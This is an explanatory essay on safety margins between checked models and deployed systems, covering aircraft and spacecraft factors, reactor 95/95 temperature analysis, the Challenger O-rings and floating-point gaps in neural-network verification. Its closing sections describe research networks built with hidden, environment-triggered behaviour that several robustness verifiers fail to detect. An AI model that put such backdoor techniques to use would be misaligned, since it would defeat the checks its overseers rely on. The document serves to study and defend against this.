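# Safety margins between what was checked and what runs in AI systems

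## What a safety margin is and what gap it has to cover

A safety margin is a deliberate distance between the point where something fails and the point its makers or users allow it to reach. A crane cable that snaps at 10 tonnes might be rated for 5. The crew could probably lift 8 tonnes on most days, but the 10-tonne figure came from pulling sample lengths on a test bench. The cable on the crane hangs in the rain, runs over a worn pulley and sometimes takes its load with a jerk. The 5-tonne margin is meant to cover these differences between the test and actual use.

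AI developers have a similar problem. They prove a property of a neural network in exact arithmetic, train a robot in a simulator, or test a chatbot on a fixed set of questions, and then release something that differs from what they checked. Many leave a safety margin to cover the difference, for instance by setting a filter's cutoff so low that it also blocks requests that are probably harmless.

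The *limit* is the value that the system must not cross, here 10 tonnes. The *margin* is the distance kept from it (5 tonnes), and the *tightened threshold* is the limit shifted to the safe side by the margin (also 5 tonnes). The *checked abstraction* is the simplified version that someone proved, simulated, measured or tested, such as the sample on the bench. The *deployed system* is what runs, with its hardware, settings, users and surroundings. The *gap* is the difference in behaviour between the two. People choose the margin to cover a gap that they did not choose and often do not know.

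Engineers often state the reserve as a ratio, called a safety factor. In *Safe Design*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2006) gives the example of a bridge with a safety factor of 2, which is calculated to bear twice the heaviest load it will meet in practice. A safety margin is an added amount, such as the minimum distance that air traffic controllers keep between aircraft. A limit L and a safety factor F give a tightened threshold of L/F and a margin of L − L/F.

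The argument for keeping a margin fits on one line. Write x for the value found in the check, y for the value in the deployed system, and d for a bound on the difference between them:

if |y − x| ≤ d and x < L − d, then y ≤ x + d < L.

Suppose a robot arm must never press on a person with more than 100 newtons, and its developers believe their simulator is accurate to within 10. They lower the threshold in simulation to 90, and the worst simulated force is 88. If they are right about the simulator, the real arm stays at or below 98. If the simulator can be off by 15, the real arm can reach 103, but the check still passes. A million more simulator runs would give a better estimate of the worst simulated force without reducing the uncertainty about the simulator's error, so the safety argument depends on the developers' estimate of that error. Overestimating it is also a mistake, though usually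 a less serious one. If the simulator is never off by more than 3 newtons, the developers have given up 7 newtons of usable force unnecessarily.

### Three ways to choose the size

The oldest method is to use a number that has worked before. For large aircraft in the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) prescribes a factor of 1.5 on the "limit load". In *Moving Aerospace Structural Design Practice to a Load and Resistance Factor Approach*, the NASA engineers Larsen and Raju define this as the largest load expected on the structure of any aircraft in the fleet during its lifetime. Despite its name, the limit load therefore corresponds to the tightened threshold. The actual limit is the "ultimate load", which is 1.5 times as high.

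The 1.5 factor has no single derivation. According to Zipay, Modlin and Larsen, in *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, the nominal factor in the early 1920s was 2.0. The US Army Air Corps adopted 1.5 in 1930, at first only for loads on the tail, and made it a formal design requirement in 1934. A large part of the case for it was that aircraft with an inferred factor of 1.5 were already flying safely. Toxicology has a similar number. Hansson's encyclopedia entry *Safety Factors* traces it to 1954, when two toxicologists at the US Food and Drug Administration proposed dividing a dose harmless to laboratory animals by 100 to get an acceptable daily intake for people. Toxicologists now often explain the 100 as 10 for the difference between animals and humans, times 10 for the differences among humans.

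Clausen and Cantwell (2007), in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, compare safety factors to the rule that a driver should stay three seconds behind the car in front. The rule combines reaction times, brakes and the value of arriving soon into one figure that a driver can apply without thinking. It came from practice and assumes that the next case resembles the old ones, which is easy to forget. Spacecraft designers use a factor of 1.4, which Zipay and colleagues trace to the booster of the X-20, an early US space plane. The booster's designers paired it with a second factor of 1.1 against permanent deformation. NASA's programmes kept the 1.4 but accepted 1.0 for permanent deformation, and added controls on flight loads to compensate for the smaller margin.

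When both systems have a mathematical description, one can sometimes prove a bound on the gap. *Towards composition of conformant systems* (2015) covers the case where engineers start from a simple model of a machine and later add the time delays and physical effects they had left out. Results about the simple model carry over to the detailed one only once the engineers have quantified how closely the two models' behavior matches. *Formal Verification of Safety Critical Autonomous Systems via Bayesian Optimization* (2020) proves a theorem close to the one-line argument above. The theorem uses a safety score that is zero or higher when the model meets its requirement. If the model tracks the real machine to within ε with probability 1 − λ, and the model's worst score is at least a fixed multiple of ε, then the real machine meets the requirement with probability at least 1 − λ.

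This method assumes that the real machine matches the description in the proof, and it has limited use in machine learning. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) notes that formal methods can certify a network against some narrow classes of attack, such as changes to an image below a set size, but do not scale to large, deep networks. For those networks, developers have to fall back on testing.

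Testing leads to the statistical method, in which engineers measure or simulate many cases and set the margin so that nearly all of them fall inside it. Larsen and Raju describe how spacecraft engineers simulate lift-off with randomly varied inputs and take the load that 99.87 percent of cases stay below. The 95/95 rule for nuclear reactors is another example. The method assumes that the sample resembles the cases that will occur in use, and that the engineers know the shape of the distribution far out in its tail, which they often don't. Hansson points out that strength data for a material may fit two distributions equally well, and that these agree in the middle but diverge widely in the tails, where structures break. Another problem, which Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) describe in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, is that a system that makes only a few predictions can do much worse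 than its average risk, even if the developers estimated that average correctly.

The statistical method also depends partly on custom. The engineers who wrote statistical factors into US building codes chose them to match the reliability of existing structures judged safe from experience. The research for steel buildings took seven years. Larsen and Raju add that NASA had set no target for reliability against structural failure, so it would have to choose one before starting a similar effort.

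### Whether a margin protects against unknown errors

Philosophers of engineering have defended the customary safety factor by arguing that it covers things no calculation can. In *Principles of engineering safety*, Möller and Hansson (2008) sort 24 principles of safety engineering into four groups, including "safety reserves", and argue that the distinction between risk and uncertainty helps explain the principles. Under uncertainty, unlike risk, the probabilities are unknown, and the list of possible outcomes may be incomplete.

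Hansson applies this to safety factors. In the standard accounts, a safety factor compensates for five things: higher loads than foreseen, worse material than foreseen, an imperfect theory of how the structure fails, unknown failure mechanisms, and human error. Statistics can help with the loads and the material. The other three are mistakes in the theory or in its use, and it is hard to make a calculation account for the possibility that it is wrong. Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, conclude that engineers need both probabilistic analysis and safety factors. Probabilistic analysis is good for setting priorities and comparing safety measures, and safety factors remain indispensable for dangers to which nobody can attach a meaningful probability.

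Varshney and Alemzadeh apply the idea to machine learning. They write θ for the unknown way in which the data a model meets in use may differ from its training data. They propose choosing a model that keeps the gap between its risk and the best achievable risk as small as possible under the worst θ. Here too the guarantee depends on a bound, because it holds only for the values of θ that the developers thought to include.

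The main reply is that a factor hides how much risk is left. Suzanne Lacasse (2022), of the Norwegian Geotechnical Institute, argues that a slope with a factor of 1.5 gives an impression of certainty, while the same 1.5 can go with a wide range of failure probabilities. A formula that Larsen and Raju quote from the building codes makes it possible to see how wide. It defines a reliability index

β = ln(R/Q) / √(V_R² + V_Q²),

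where R is the mean strength, Q the mean load, and the two V's are their relative spreads (standard deviation divided by mean). Take a mean strength 1.5 times the mean load. If strength and load each vary by 10 percent, β is about 2.9. If each varies by 30 percent, β is about 0.96. Assuming that both follow lognormal distributions, the chance of failure is roughly 0.2 percent in the first case and 17 percent in the second.

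Other engineers deny that factors cover human error. Thorburn and MacArthur regard gross error in design or construction as the greatest risk to the public, and think that too much emphasis on factors disguises it. *Enhancement of structural safety by safety factors* (2021) attributes far more structural failures to human error than to other causes, and says that factors do not cover it. Zipay and colleagues take an equally firm view of aircraft. They say the factor of 1.5 is intended to cover loads above the expected maximum, the bending that such loads cause, and parts that came out slightly thin. They exclude faulty analysis, poor design, variable material and misdrilled holes, and consider it luck if the factor saves an aircraft from one of these.

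The dispute is about what engineers may count on, since spare strength works the same way whatever uses it up. A wing with a safety factor of 1.5 survives ordinary flight even if the stress is 20 percent higher than an analyst calculated. It also survives if the analysis is right and a storm loads it 30 percent beyond the expected maximum. If both happen at once, the stress is 1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56 times the design value, and the wing breaks. So Hansson is right that a reserve can absorb a mistake nobody foresaw, and Zipay and colleagues are right that nobody should plan on it, because the mistake uses up strength that was meant for the storm. A gross error may also be larger than any practical reserve.

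A larger safety margin does not always make a system safer. The textbook chapter *Safety* gives an example from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. Thicker walls make a gas tank less likely to burst, but if it does burst, the pressure may be higher and the explosion worse. A relief valve might improve safety more than thicker walls would.

### Where the gap comes from

Some of the gap arises in *implementation*, when the thing built differs from the thing analysed. Engineers could not model the exact thickness of every part of the Space Shuttle, so for parts where strength was critical, the rules let them assume up to 1.10 times the minimum thickness on the drawing. A part could therefore be 9 percent thinner than the calculation assumed and still be within tolerance.

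*Changed conditions* create a gap even when the implementation is perfect. The National Academies describe medical imaging systems that learn from patients at a university hospital and then make more errors at a hospital serving veterans or rural communities, where cases that were rare at the university hospital are common. Moving from a simulator to the physical world is the same kind of change.

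*Passing time* can open the gap without anyone making a decision. In December 2020 a slope of unstable clay gave way at Gjerdrum in Norway, and 1,600 people had to leave their homes. Lacasse notes that the calculated safety factor had been very low for a long time, which could not by itself explain why the slope failed when it did. Meanwhile a creek, swollen by runoff from new development, had been eroding the foot of the slope, so any margin computed in the 1990s no longer described the slope as it was in 2020.

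A different kind of gap arises when developers check a *proxy measure* instead of the harm itself. Varshney and Alemzadeh point out that the loss functions used in machine learning measure an abstract distance between a prediction and the right answer, whereas the real concern may be loss of life. A developer can keep the proxy well below its limit and still not know how much harm that permits. This gap is probably the hardest to bound, because d compares two quantities and the developers have measured only one.

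The last source is an *adversary*. A gap is *adversarial* when someone or something actively searches for it and widens it. For example, researchers made a vision model read a stop sign as a speed limit sign by putting a few small stickers on it in carefully chosen places. An optimisation process can also act as an adversary, because pushing a measured score upward tends to find the places where the score is wrong.

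### Random variation and deliberate search

A margin that is ample for random variation can be far too small against a search for the most damaging change. The reason is geometric. A greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels is a point in a space of 10,000 dimensions. A linear classifier scores the image by adding up weighted pixel values, and answers "stop sign" when the score is above zero. In this example, the weights are scaled so that a change of length 1 in the most damaging direction lowers the score by 1, and the image scores just under 1.

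Random noise of length 10 spreads over all 10,000 directions, and only one of them affects the score, so the score typically shifts by 10 divided by the square root of 10,000, or 0.1. In a million random trials the largest drop would be about 0.5, so a tester would see no errors and might set d at 0.5 with some confidence. An attacker who puts the whole length into the direction that lowers the score can lower it by 10, and a length of 1 is enough to change the answer.

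*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, 2015) proves in general that a linear classifier's tolerance to random noise exceeds its tolerance to an attack by a factor proportional to the square root of the dimension. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) shows that an attacker who can search only a random 1 percent of the dimensions still succeeds, with high probability, with a change about 10 times the smallest possible one. In the example, that change has a length of 10, while purely random noise would need a length of about 100.

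Experiments on modern networks, which are not linear, show the same pattern. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) compared simple attacks with large random disturbances on several standard datasets. Random noise changed the model's answer only after many tries, and the noise had to be much larger than the smallest successful attack on the same image. The paper also proves that, under its assumptions, the chance of hitting a damaging change at random shrinks exponentially as the dimension grows. It describes other settings where that chance stays above a fixed level, so random testing can find damaging changes in those settings.

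For an adversarial gap, then, developers have to estimate d by searching for the worst case themselves. A successful attack proves a lower bound on d, but failing to find a better attack doesn't prove that none exists.

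## Two engineering precedents: reactor temperature limits and the Challenger O-rings

Engineers can study accidents such as burst pipes by random sampling because nobody chooses where a pipe will burst to do the most damage. US reactor licensing relies on this sampling, which gives the safety margin a stated statistical meaning. The officials who cleared the Space Shuttle *Challenger* to fly also had a number for their safety margin, but the margin was illusory.

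### Calculating the temperature of reactor fuel

In a water-cooled reactor the uranium fuel sits in thin metal tubes called cladding. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, the chain reaction stops but the fuel keeps giving off heat, and an emergency system has to get water back into the core before the cladding overheats. Operators cannot test this by breaking a pipe at a working plant, so they calculate the cladding temperature with a computer code. *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, limits the calculated peak cladding temperature to 2,200°F (about 1,200°C). The computer code is the checked abstraction, and the reactor during an accident is the deployed system.

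From 1974, operators had to do the calculation using Appendix K, a list of pessimistic assumptions to build into the code. One is that the fuel gives off 20 percent more heat after shutdown than the standard curve predicts. *Best-judgment analysis of emergency core cooling system performance* describes the aim as a conservative upper bound on the temperature, and notes that nobody had quantified how conservative it was. Stacking assumptions this way almost certainly produces a margin, but one of unknown size. It also makes surprises hard to notice, because nobody expects the calculated temperature to match a measured one.

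Later research showed that the margin was large. In *Best-Estimate Calculations of Emergency Core Cooling System Performance* (1989), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reports that cladding in a real accident would stay much cooler than the Appendix K calculations suggested. Some plants were running under unnecessary restrictions, and engineers were spending time on assumptions they knew were physically wrong.

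Since 1988, operators have been allowed to use a method called best estimate plus uncertainty instead. With this method, the code should predict the average of the experimental data rather than an upper bound. Engineers then estimate how far off the prediction could be and compare the upper end of that range with 2,200°F. If the code omits a physical effect, they normally add it to the uncertainty rather than raise the prediction.

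The regulation requires only "a high level of probability" that the temperature stays below the limit. NRC staff accept a 95 percent probability, mainly because they already used that level for other questions about heat and coolant flow.

### The 95/95 rule

Engineers can find the temperature that 95 percent of cases stay below by assuming that the results follow a bell curve. The NRC allows this if they can justify the assumption. The exact value for a bell curve is 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, but the NRC accepts two, to allow for the chance that the results follow a different distribution. Another method needs no assumption about the distribution's shape. The statistician Samuel Wilks published it in 1941, and the German nuclear safety institute GRS brought it into nuclear engineering in the early 1990s, according to *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of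 radiological contamination* (2017).

The engineers assign a probability distribution to every uncertain input, such as the initial power level or the time a valve takes to open. For each run, they draw a value for each input at random, run the code and record the peak temperature. After 59 runs, they compare the highest temperature with the limit.

Pál and Makai (2013), in *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis*, show where the 59 comes from. If 95 percent of all possible runs stay below a temperature T, then 59 independent runs all stay below T with probability 0.95^59, or about 0.049. The highest temperature among them is therefore above T with probability of about 0.951. With 58 runs, that probability is about 0.949, just short of 95 percent.

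The same reasoning works for any share ε of extreme cases. The chance that N random runs include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − ε)^N,

and reaching a confidence of β takes N ≥ ln(1 − β) / ln(1 − ε) runs. For 95 percent confidence, N is roughly 3/ε. Sampling at least one of the worst 1 percent of cases takes 299 runs, or 459 for 99 percent confidence. For a one-in-a-million case it takes about 3 million. The number of uncertain inputs makes no difference, which is a large part of the method's appeal when each run of the code is slow.

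One of the two 95s is a share of possible accidents, and the other is the chance that the hottest of 59 runs is at least as hot as that share. If the hottest run is below 2,200°F, the engineers can be 95 percent confident that at least 95 percent of possible accidents stay below the limit, but up to one in twenty may still exceed it. If 1 percent of possible accidents exceed the limit, the chance that all 59 runs stay below it is 0.99^59, or 55 percent.

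Pál and Makai also object that the result is not repeatable. They simulated 1,000 sets of 59 values from a skewed distribution whose 95th percentile is about 27.7. The sets' highest values ranged from 22 to 132, and 940 of them were above the 95th percentile. This is close to the 952 expected in theory, so the rule worked as intended. But when an analyst repeats the exercise, the new maximum is higher than the old one half the time. In *Statistical considerations on safety analysis* (2005), they had already concluded that the method needs a larger safety margin to compensate.

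Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, object that Wilks' method is too cautious. For a bell curve, it put the 95th percentile at 2.31 standard deviations above the mean instead of 1.645. The highest of 59 values is usually too high, and it also varies a lot from one set of runs to another. Engineers can reduce both problems by running the code more times and taking a lower-ranked value. For example, the second highest of 93 runs gives the same 95/95 guarantee.

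The variation also lets analysts cheat or fool themselves. At a plant where T is exactly 2,200°F, all 59 runs in a set stay below the limit only about 5 percent of the time. If the analysts run up to ten sets and report only a set that passes, their chance of getting a passing set rises to 39 percent.

### Errors that more runs cannot reveal

The 95 percent refers to the accidents that the engineers described to the code. Pál and Makai note that engineers usually set the input distributions by judgement. If they make a distribution too narrow, T comes out too low, and the 59 runs will estimate the wrong T. An error in the code also leads to a wrong estimate, because it is present in every run.

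Experiments are the main check on the code. The NRC wants engineers to compare the code's predictions with tests of single processes and with "integral" tests, which imitate a whole accident. They should compare several quantities besides the peak temperature, since two errors can cancel out in a single number. Most test facilities are much smaller than a reactor, so engineers must also show that the results apply at full size. If a code cannot be scaled up and its predictions are too low, the NRC will not accept it.

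Most integral tests use electrically heated rods instead of nuclear fuel, so they reveal little about how uranium pellets conduct heat, how much heat the pellets produce after shutdown, or how hot cladding reacts with water. Engineers have to estimate these uncertainties separately.

As uranium fuel ages, it conducts heat less well, and models from the reactor manufacturer Westinghouse may not have accounted for this. The NRC had warned the industry about this in 2009. Power Magazine's *NRC Asks 11 Plants to Evaluate Fuel Performance under Accident Conditions* reports that Westinghouse told the agency in December 2011 that the effect could raise the peak temperature by more than 100°F in a worst-case accident. Eleven plants that used its models had reported peaks above 2,000°F, so an increase that large could use up half or more of their margin below the limit.

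At one of them, Unit 1 of the Cook plant in Michigan, the correction was far larger. Indiana and Michigan Power's *Updated Final Safety Analysis Report* gives an original peak of 2,128°F, 72°F below the limit. The company added 384°F for the ageing of the fuel, including an allowance for how local peaks in power decline over time. This addition alone would have raised the peak to 2,512°F, well over the limit. The company also subtracted 381°F for changes to the inputs describing how the plant operates. The final figure was 2,131°F, only 3°F above the original, so comparing the two totals would not reveal how large the adjustments were.

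### "A safety factor of three"

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between segments of the Space Shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters. On 28 January 1986, hot gas escaped through a joint in *Challenger*'s right booster, and the shuttle broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Rogers Commission's report on the accident, the physicist Richard Feynman examined how NASA had reacted to earlier warnings.

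On a flight a year before, hot gas had eroded an O-ring to a depth of one third of its radius. In an experiment, engineers had cut into a ring and found that it failed only when the cut was one radius deep. Officials reviewing *Challenger*'s readiness divided one depth by the other and spoke of "a safety factor of three".

They had reasons for confidence. They had measured how much damage a ring could take, and their mathematical model reproduced the erosion. They also knew how the gas reached the rings. Feynman later recalled hearing in his first briefing that it came through holes in the putty inside the joints. Above all, boosters with eroded rings had flown and worked.

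A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 rocket flights, about 1 in 25. NASA officials replied that those rockets were unmanned, and that crewed spaceflight had such a good record that it called for engineering judgement instead of numerical probabilities. Feynman accepted that careful selection and inspection of parts might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100, and that testing could not practically confirm a rate as low as management's figure of 1 in 100,000. But he pointed out that NASA was citing the record of crewed flights while refusing to calculate a failure rate from it.

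The shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a vehicle. By the sample-size formula, 24 successes rule out only failure rates above about 12 percent, at 95 percent confidence, and this assumes that the next flight resembles the earlier ones. *Challenger* took off on a colder morning than any shuttle before it, and cold rubber is slower to spring back and seal a joint.

Feynman objected mainly to the use of the term "safety factor". If engineers design a bridge to bear three times its expected load without cracking, and a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the design has failed. The bridge is still standing, but in his words "there was no safety factor at all". The designers of the booster had not meant the O-rings to erode, so the acceptable depth of erosion was zero, and earlier flights had already exceeded it. Officials had divided the depth at which a ring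 failed by a depth they happened to have observed, and nothing guaranteed that the next flight would stay near the observed depth. Erosion varied between flights and between joints, and nobody understood why. Gas had also leaked past rings that it had not eaten through, so depth did not reliably measure how close a seal was to failing.

The mathematical model did not help much. It assumed that erosion grows as the 0.58 power of the heat reaching the O-ring, an exponent engineers had fitted to data on a similar material. Some data points lay at twice the fitted curve and others at half, so an expected erosion of one third of the radius could turn out to be two thirds. If the gas also delivered twice the expected heat, the formula would multiply the erosion by 2^0.58, or about 1.5, bringing it to the full radius. The strength of the gas stream depended on the holes in the putty, which nobody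 could predict.

Feynman found a similar loss of margin in the shuttle's main engines. The original rule allowed an engine to run for a given time only if two sample engines had each run twice as long without failure. NASA later applied the rule to separate components. When turbine blades in a fuel pump cracked after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA set their limit at 1,375 seconds, which abandoned the factor of two. The cracks could have started any time after the previous inspection at 1,100 seconds, and later tests found some at 1,150. NASA argued that only a broken blade counted as a failure, since inspectors could find and replace cracked ones in time. Feynman allowed that this might be true, but asked how anyone knew that a crack would always grow slowly enough.

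### How to read a partly used margin

A safety margin has worked as intended when a storm uses up part of a wing's spare strength, because the engineers predicted that such storms would happen and roughly how often. If a beam cracks under the expected load, as in Feynman's example, the engineers did not predict the cracking, so their analysis was wrong however much strength is left.

Best estimate plus uncertainty lets engineers check such predictions. Suppose they calculate a temperature that 95 percent of test results should stay below. If 1 result in 20 comes out higher, the margin works as intended. If 1 in 4 does, they have underestimated the uncertainty, even if every result is below 2,200°F. For the O-rings, the prediction was no erosion, so a single eroded ring refuted it. In the notation of the previous section, the officials had learned that d, their bound on the gap, was wrong.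 They kept measuring the distance from the observed damage to the point of failure, but without a new d they could not tell from it how much damage the next flight would cause.

US reactor rules treat an unexpected result as a possible error even when the temperature stays below the limit. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, an operator who finds a change or error of more than 50°F in the calculated peak temperature must report it within 30 days, with a schedule for a new analysis or other action. The rule adds up the absolute sizes of the changes, so changes in opposite directions do not cancel. Counted this way, the adjustments at Cook Unit 1 total 765°F, although the calculated peak moved by only 3°F.

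Stopping a machine at every surprise would be too strict. The shuttle's main engines had about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of running, but only three came in the second half of that time, and Feynman credits the engineers with apparently solving many of the problems. The NRC also did not shut down the 11 plants with the Westinghouse models. According to Power Magazine, it gave them until 19 March 2012 to supply their analyses and said its staff would recommend operating restrictions if the analyses did not show compliance.

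In another case, new research on how cladding becomes brittle raised doubts about the NRC's existing criteria. In *ECCS Performance Safety Assessment and Audit Report*, the NRC reports that its staff still found enough margin at operating reactors. This reasoning looks uncomfortably like NASA's, but the NRC staff had better evidence. They relied on measurements of cladding under accident conditions, realistic power histories of the fuel and conservatism elsewhere in the calculations. NASA's engineers had adjusted their model to match the erosion it was supposed to explain, so the match was not independent evidence that they understood the joint. Some critics still dispute the 2,200°F reactor limit. In *Calculated Maximum Fuel Element Cladding Temperature*, the NRC denied two petitions from Mark Edward Leyse, who argued from experiments on bundles of fuel rods that the limit is not conservative.

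The NRC may soon leave more of these judgements to operators. Its proposed rule of July 2026, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would let operators propose alternatives to fixed limits. They could also change their methods of analysis without prior review if they had an acceptable programme for validating models and quantifying uncertainty. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* quotes the agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, as saying the proposal would remove "unnecessary conservatism", and reports that he expected a final version to reach the commission around the turn of the year.

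## Neural networks verified on paper and run in floating-point arithmetic

Developers who verify a neural network treat its numbers as exact in their proofs, but computers round them. A published standard (IEEE 754) limits the error that a single rounding can cause, so developers can calculate a bound on this part of the gap between what was checked and what runs, whereas reactor engineers have to estimate the error of their computer codes from experiments and judgement. Most verification tools include no bound on rounding error, and researchers have built networks that pass verification and then misclassify almost every image on certain machines.

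### What a robustness verifier proves

An image classifier scores every possible label and answers with the one with the highest score. An attacker can often change the answer by altering the image too slightly for a person to notice. A robustness verifier is a program that tries to prove that no such slight alteration of a given image would change the answer.

Suppose the image x* shows a 7 and the classifier says so. For each rival label, let f(x) be the score of "7" minus the score of the rival. The verifier tries to prove that

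f(x) ≥ 0 for every x within distance ε of x*.

If it succeeds for every rival, all images in that region get the label "7". A verifier is *sound* if it never certifies a false claim, and *complete* if it certifies every true one. Soundness matters more for safety, since an incomplete verifier only fails to certify some true claims.

The region contains too many images to try one by one, so verifiers calculate bounds. In the simplest method, interval bound propagation, the verifier replaces each pixel with a range of values and works out the resulting range for every neuron, layer by layer. If f is 3a − b, with pixel a between 0.4 and 0.6 and pixel b between 0.5 and 0.7, then f lies between 0.5 and 1.3, so the label stays the same throughout the region.

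### Rounding and the order of operations

The proof concerns an idealized network that calculates with exact numbers. The deployed network usually works in single precision, a format with 24 significant binary digits (about seven decimal digits), compared with 53 binary digits in double precision. After each operation, the computer rounds the result to a number the format can hold, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions.

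Just above 2^53, double precision can hold only even numbers, so 2^53 + 1 rounds to 2^53. Calculating 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 from left to right therefore gives 0, while subtracting first and then adding the 1 gives the exact answer, 1. The result also depends on the precision, since 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 calculated from left to right is 0 in single precision and 1 in double.

Neural networks mostly compute long sums, which processors split among many parallel units. The order of additions depends on the hardware, the software library and even the number of images in a batch, and on some systems it changes from run to run. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) point out in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that the standard file formats for exchanging networks do not record such details. They also show how rounding can break a simple mathematical property. In exact arithmetic,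 the function x/(1 + |x|), which some networks use, never decreases as x grows, but in single precision it drops slightly when x goes from 15 to about 15.000003.

### Theoretical and practical soundness

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier *theoretically sound* if its bounds hold for the network in exact arithmetic. They call it *practically sound* if its bounds hold for every output the deployed network can produce in its environment, which includes the number format, hardware, software and order of operations. If the order varies at random, the bounds must hold for every possible order.

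Many verifiers account for rounding, but only in their own calculations. They round the lower end of each interval down and the upper end up, so the interval always contains the exact value, but it may not contain the value that the deployed network computes. Suppose a verifier adds 2^53, −2^53 and 1 in that order. Nothing needs rounding, so the interval is [1, 1]. A machine that adds 2^53 and 1 first gets 0, which is outside that interval. If the verifier had used the machine's order, it would have placed 2^53 + 1 between 2^53 and 2^53 + 2, and the final interval would have been [0, 2], which contains both answers.

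Szász and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If the environment allows every order of addition, there are always inputs for which the interval computed in one order misses the result of another. A verifier is safe if it uses the same order as the machine. If that order is unknown, the verifier would have to find the order that gives the lowest result, and the obvious candidates, such as adding the largest numbers first, do not always give it. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding it is NP-hard, which would mean that no known method is fast for long sums in general. More advanced verifiers track how neurons depend on each other instead of treating each range separately. But for a plain sum of constants, their calculation reduces to interval arithmetic or gives slightly wider bounds, so they have the same weakness.

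To test real verifiers, researchers made five altered versions of a network that recognises handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Each has hidden behaviour that depends on the environment and not on the image. Two versions react to the precision and three to the order of additions. The versions classify 98.11 percent of the test images correctly when they behave normally and 0.11 percent when the hidden behaviour is active. In one version, running on a graphics processor (GPU) with the PyTorch library, processing the images one at a time instead of ten at a time was enough to activate the hidden behaviour.

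They then ran eight well-known verifiers, in ten configurations, on the first 100 test images. A practically sound verifier would have certified none of these images.

- All ten configurations missed the hidden behaviour in a version that misbehaves at a different precision from the verifier's own.
- All ten detected it in the easiest of the three order-dependent versions.
- For the intermediate version, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono detected it. MIPVerify, MN-BaB, GCP-CROWN and all three configurations of β-CROWN missed it.
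- All ten missed it in the hardest version.

Szász and colleagues attribute the successes on the intermediate version to luck. Some verifiers used wider intervals than necessary or happened to add in a different order, so their bounds included the bad output.

The hidden behaviour of the hardest version did not appear in any of the eight environments the researchers tried, so a developer who knew the deployment environment might reasonably call it harmless there. The researchers answer that the possible orders of operations in a complex environment are so hard to determine that a verifier should cover all of them. The failure on precision is harder to excuse, since single and double precision are both in everyday use.

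All these networks had been sabotaged, and the danger looks much smaller for ordinary ones. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, looked for false certificates on three normally trained image classifiers, using a certifier whose own code had a formal proof of correctness. False certificates existed for all three, but only at distances between roughly 4 × 10^−8 and 2 × 10^−6. People normally use the certifier on these networks at distances of 0.14 to 0.3. At these larger distances, Murray searched around every certified test image for an ordinary 8-bit image with a different label and found none. So the gap matters mostly to someone who verifies a network from a supplier they don't trust.

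### Demanding a larger score difference

The obvious fix is to require f(x) ≥ δ instead of f(x) ≥ 0. The margin δ must be larger than d, the bound on the difference between the exact and deployed results.

Numerical analysts have a standard bound for this. If a computer adds n terms whose absolute values sum to S, then in any order the error is at most

((1 + u)^n − 1) × S, or about n × u × S when n × u is small.

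The largest relative error of one rounding, u, is 2^−24 in single precision. Suppose a score difference is a sum of 10,000 terms whose absolute values add up to 100. The error can reach 10,000 × 2^−24 × 100, or about 0.06. A certified difference of 0.01 therefore doesn't guarantee the label, because the deployed network could compute −0.05 and give the other one. If the certified difference is 0.1, the computed difference is at least 0.04 and the label stays the same.

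The same bound is about 10^−10 in double precision, which is negligible, but about 13,000 in 16-bit half precision, which is larger than any realistic score difference.

The bound is usually much larger than the actual error. If the rounding errors were random in sign, they would mostly cancel, and the typical error in single precision would be closer to 0.0006. A developer who measured the errors of many ordinary networks might therefore choose a δ of 0.01 and never see an error exceed it.

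In a real network, each layer passes its errors on to the next. At each layer in turn, Murray's method multiplies the previous layer's error bound by the most that that layer can stretch a difference, then adds the new rounding error. For a certificate, it takes the score difference that the deployed network computes at x* and subtracts the rounding error at x*, the most that the exact score difference can change within distance ε, and the rounding error at the neighbouring image. The result must be above zero. The table shows the percentage of test images Murray could certify in single precision.

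| Test images | Ignoring the network's rounding | With the rounding margin | With a margin tightened by measurement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST (digits) | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| EMNIST-ByClass (letters and digits) | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| CIFAR-10 (colour photographs) | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |

For the last column, Murray also ran each network in double precision and measured how far the single-precision values were from it. These measurements replace some of the worst-case assumptions. The margin removed few certificates except on CIFAR-10, where it removed more than half. Rounding errors grow with the size of the input, and CIFAR-10 images are much larger relative to ε (a ratio of 207, against 35). Network size doesn't explain the difference, because the EMNIST-ByClass network has the same architecture. In half precision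 the method certified nothing, and in double precision the margin removed no certificates.

### Networks designed to defeat the margin

A fixed δ works only while S stays moderate, and whoever chooses the weights controls S. In the sum 2^53 + 1 − 2^53, S is about 2^54. The exact answer is 1, but the formula allows an error of about 6 in double precision. The actual error is 1, ten times a δ of 0.1.

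In the networks that Szász and colleagues built, the designer decides what the network does once the hidden behaviour is active, so the deployed score can differ from the exact score by as much as the designer likes. Raising δ does not help, because the designer can also make the certified score difference larger. The gap is adversarial in the sense of the first section, and d cannot be estimated from experience with ordinary networks.

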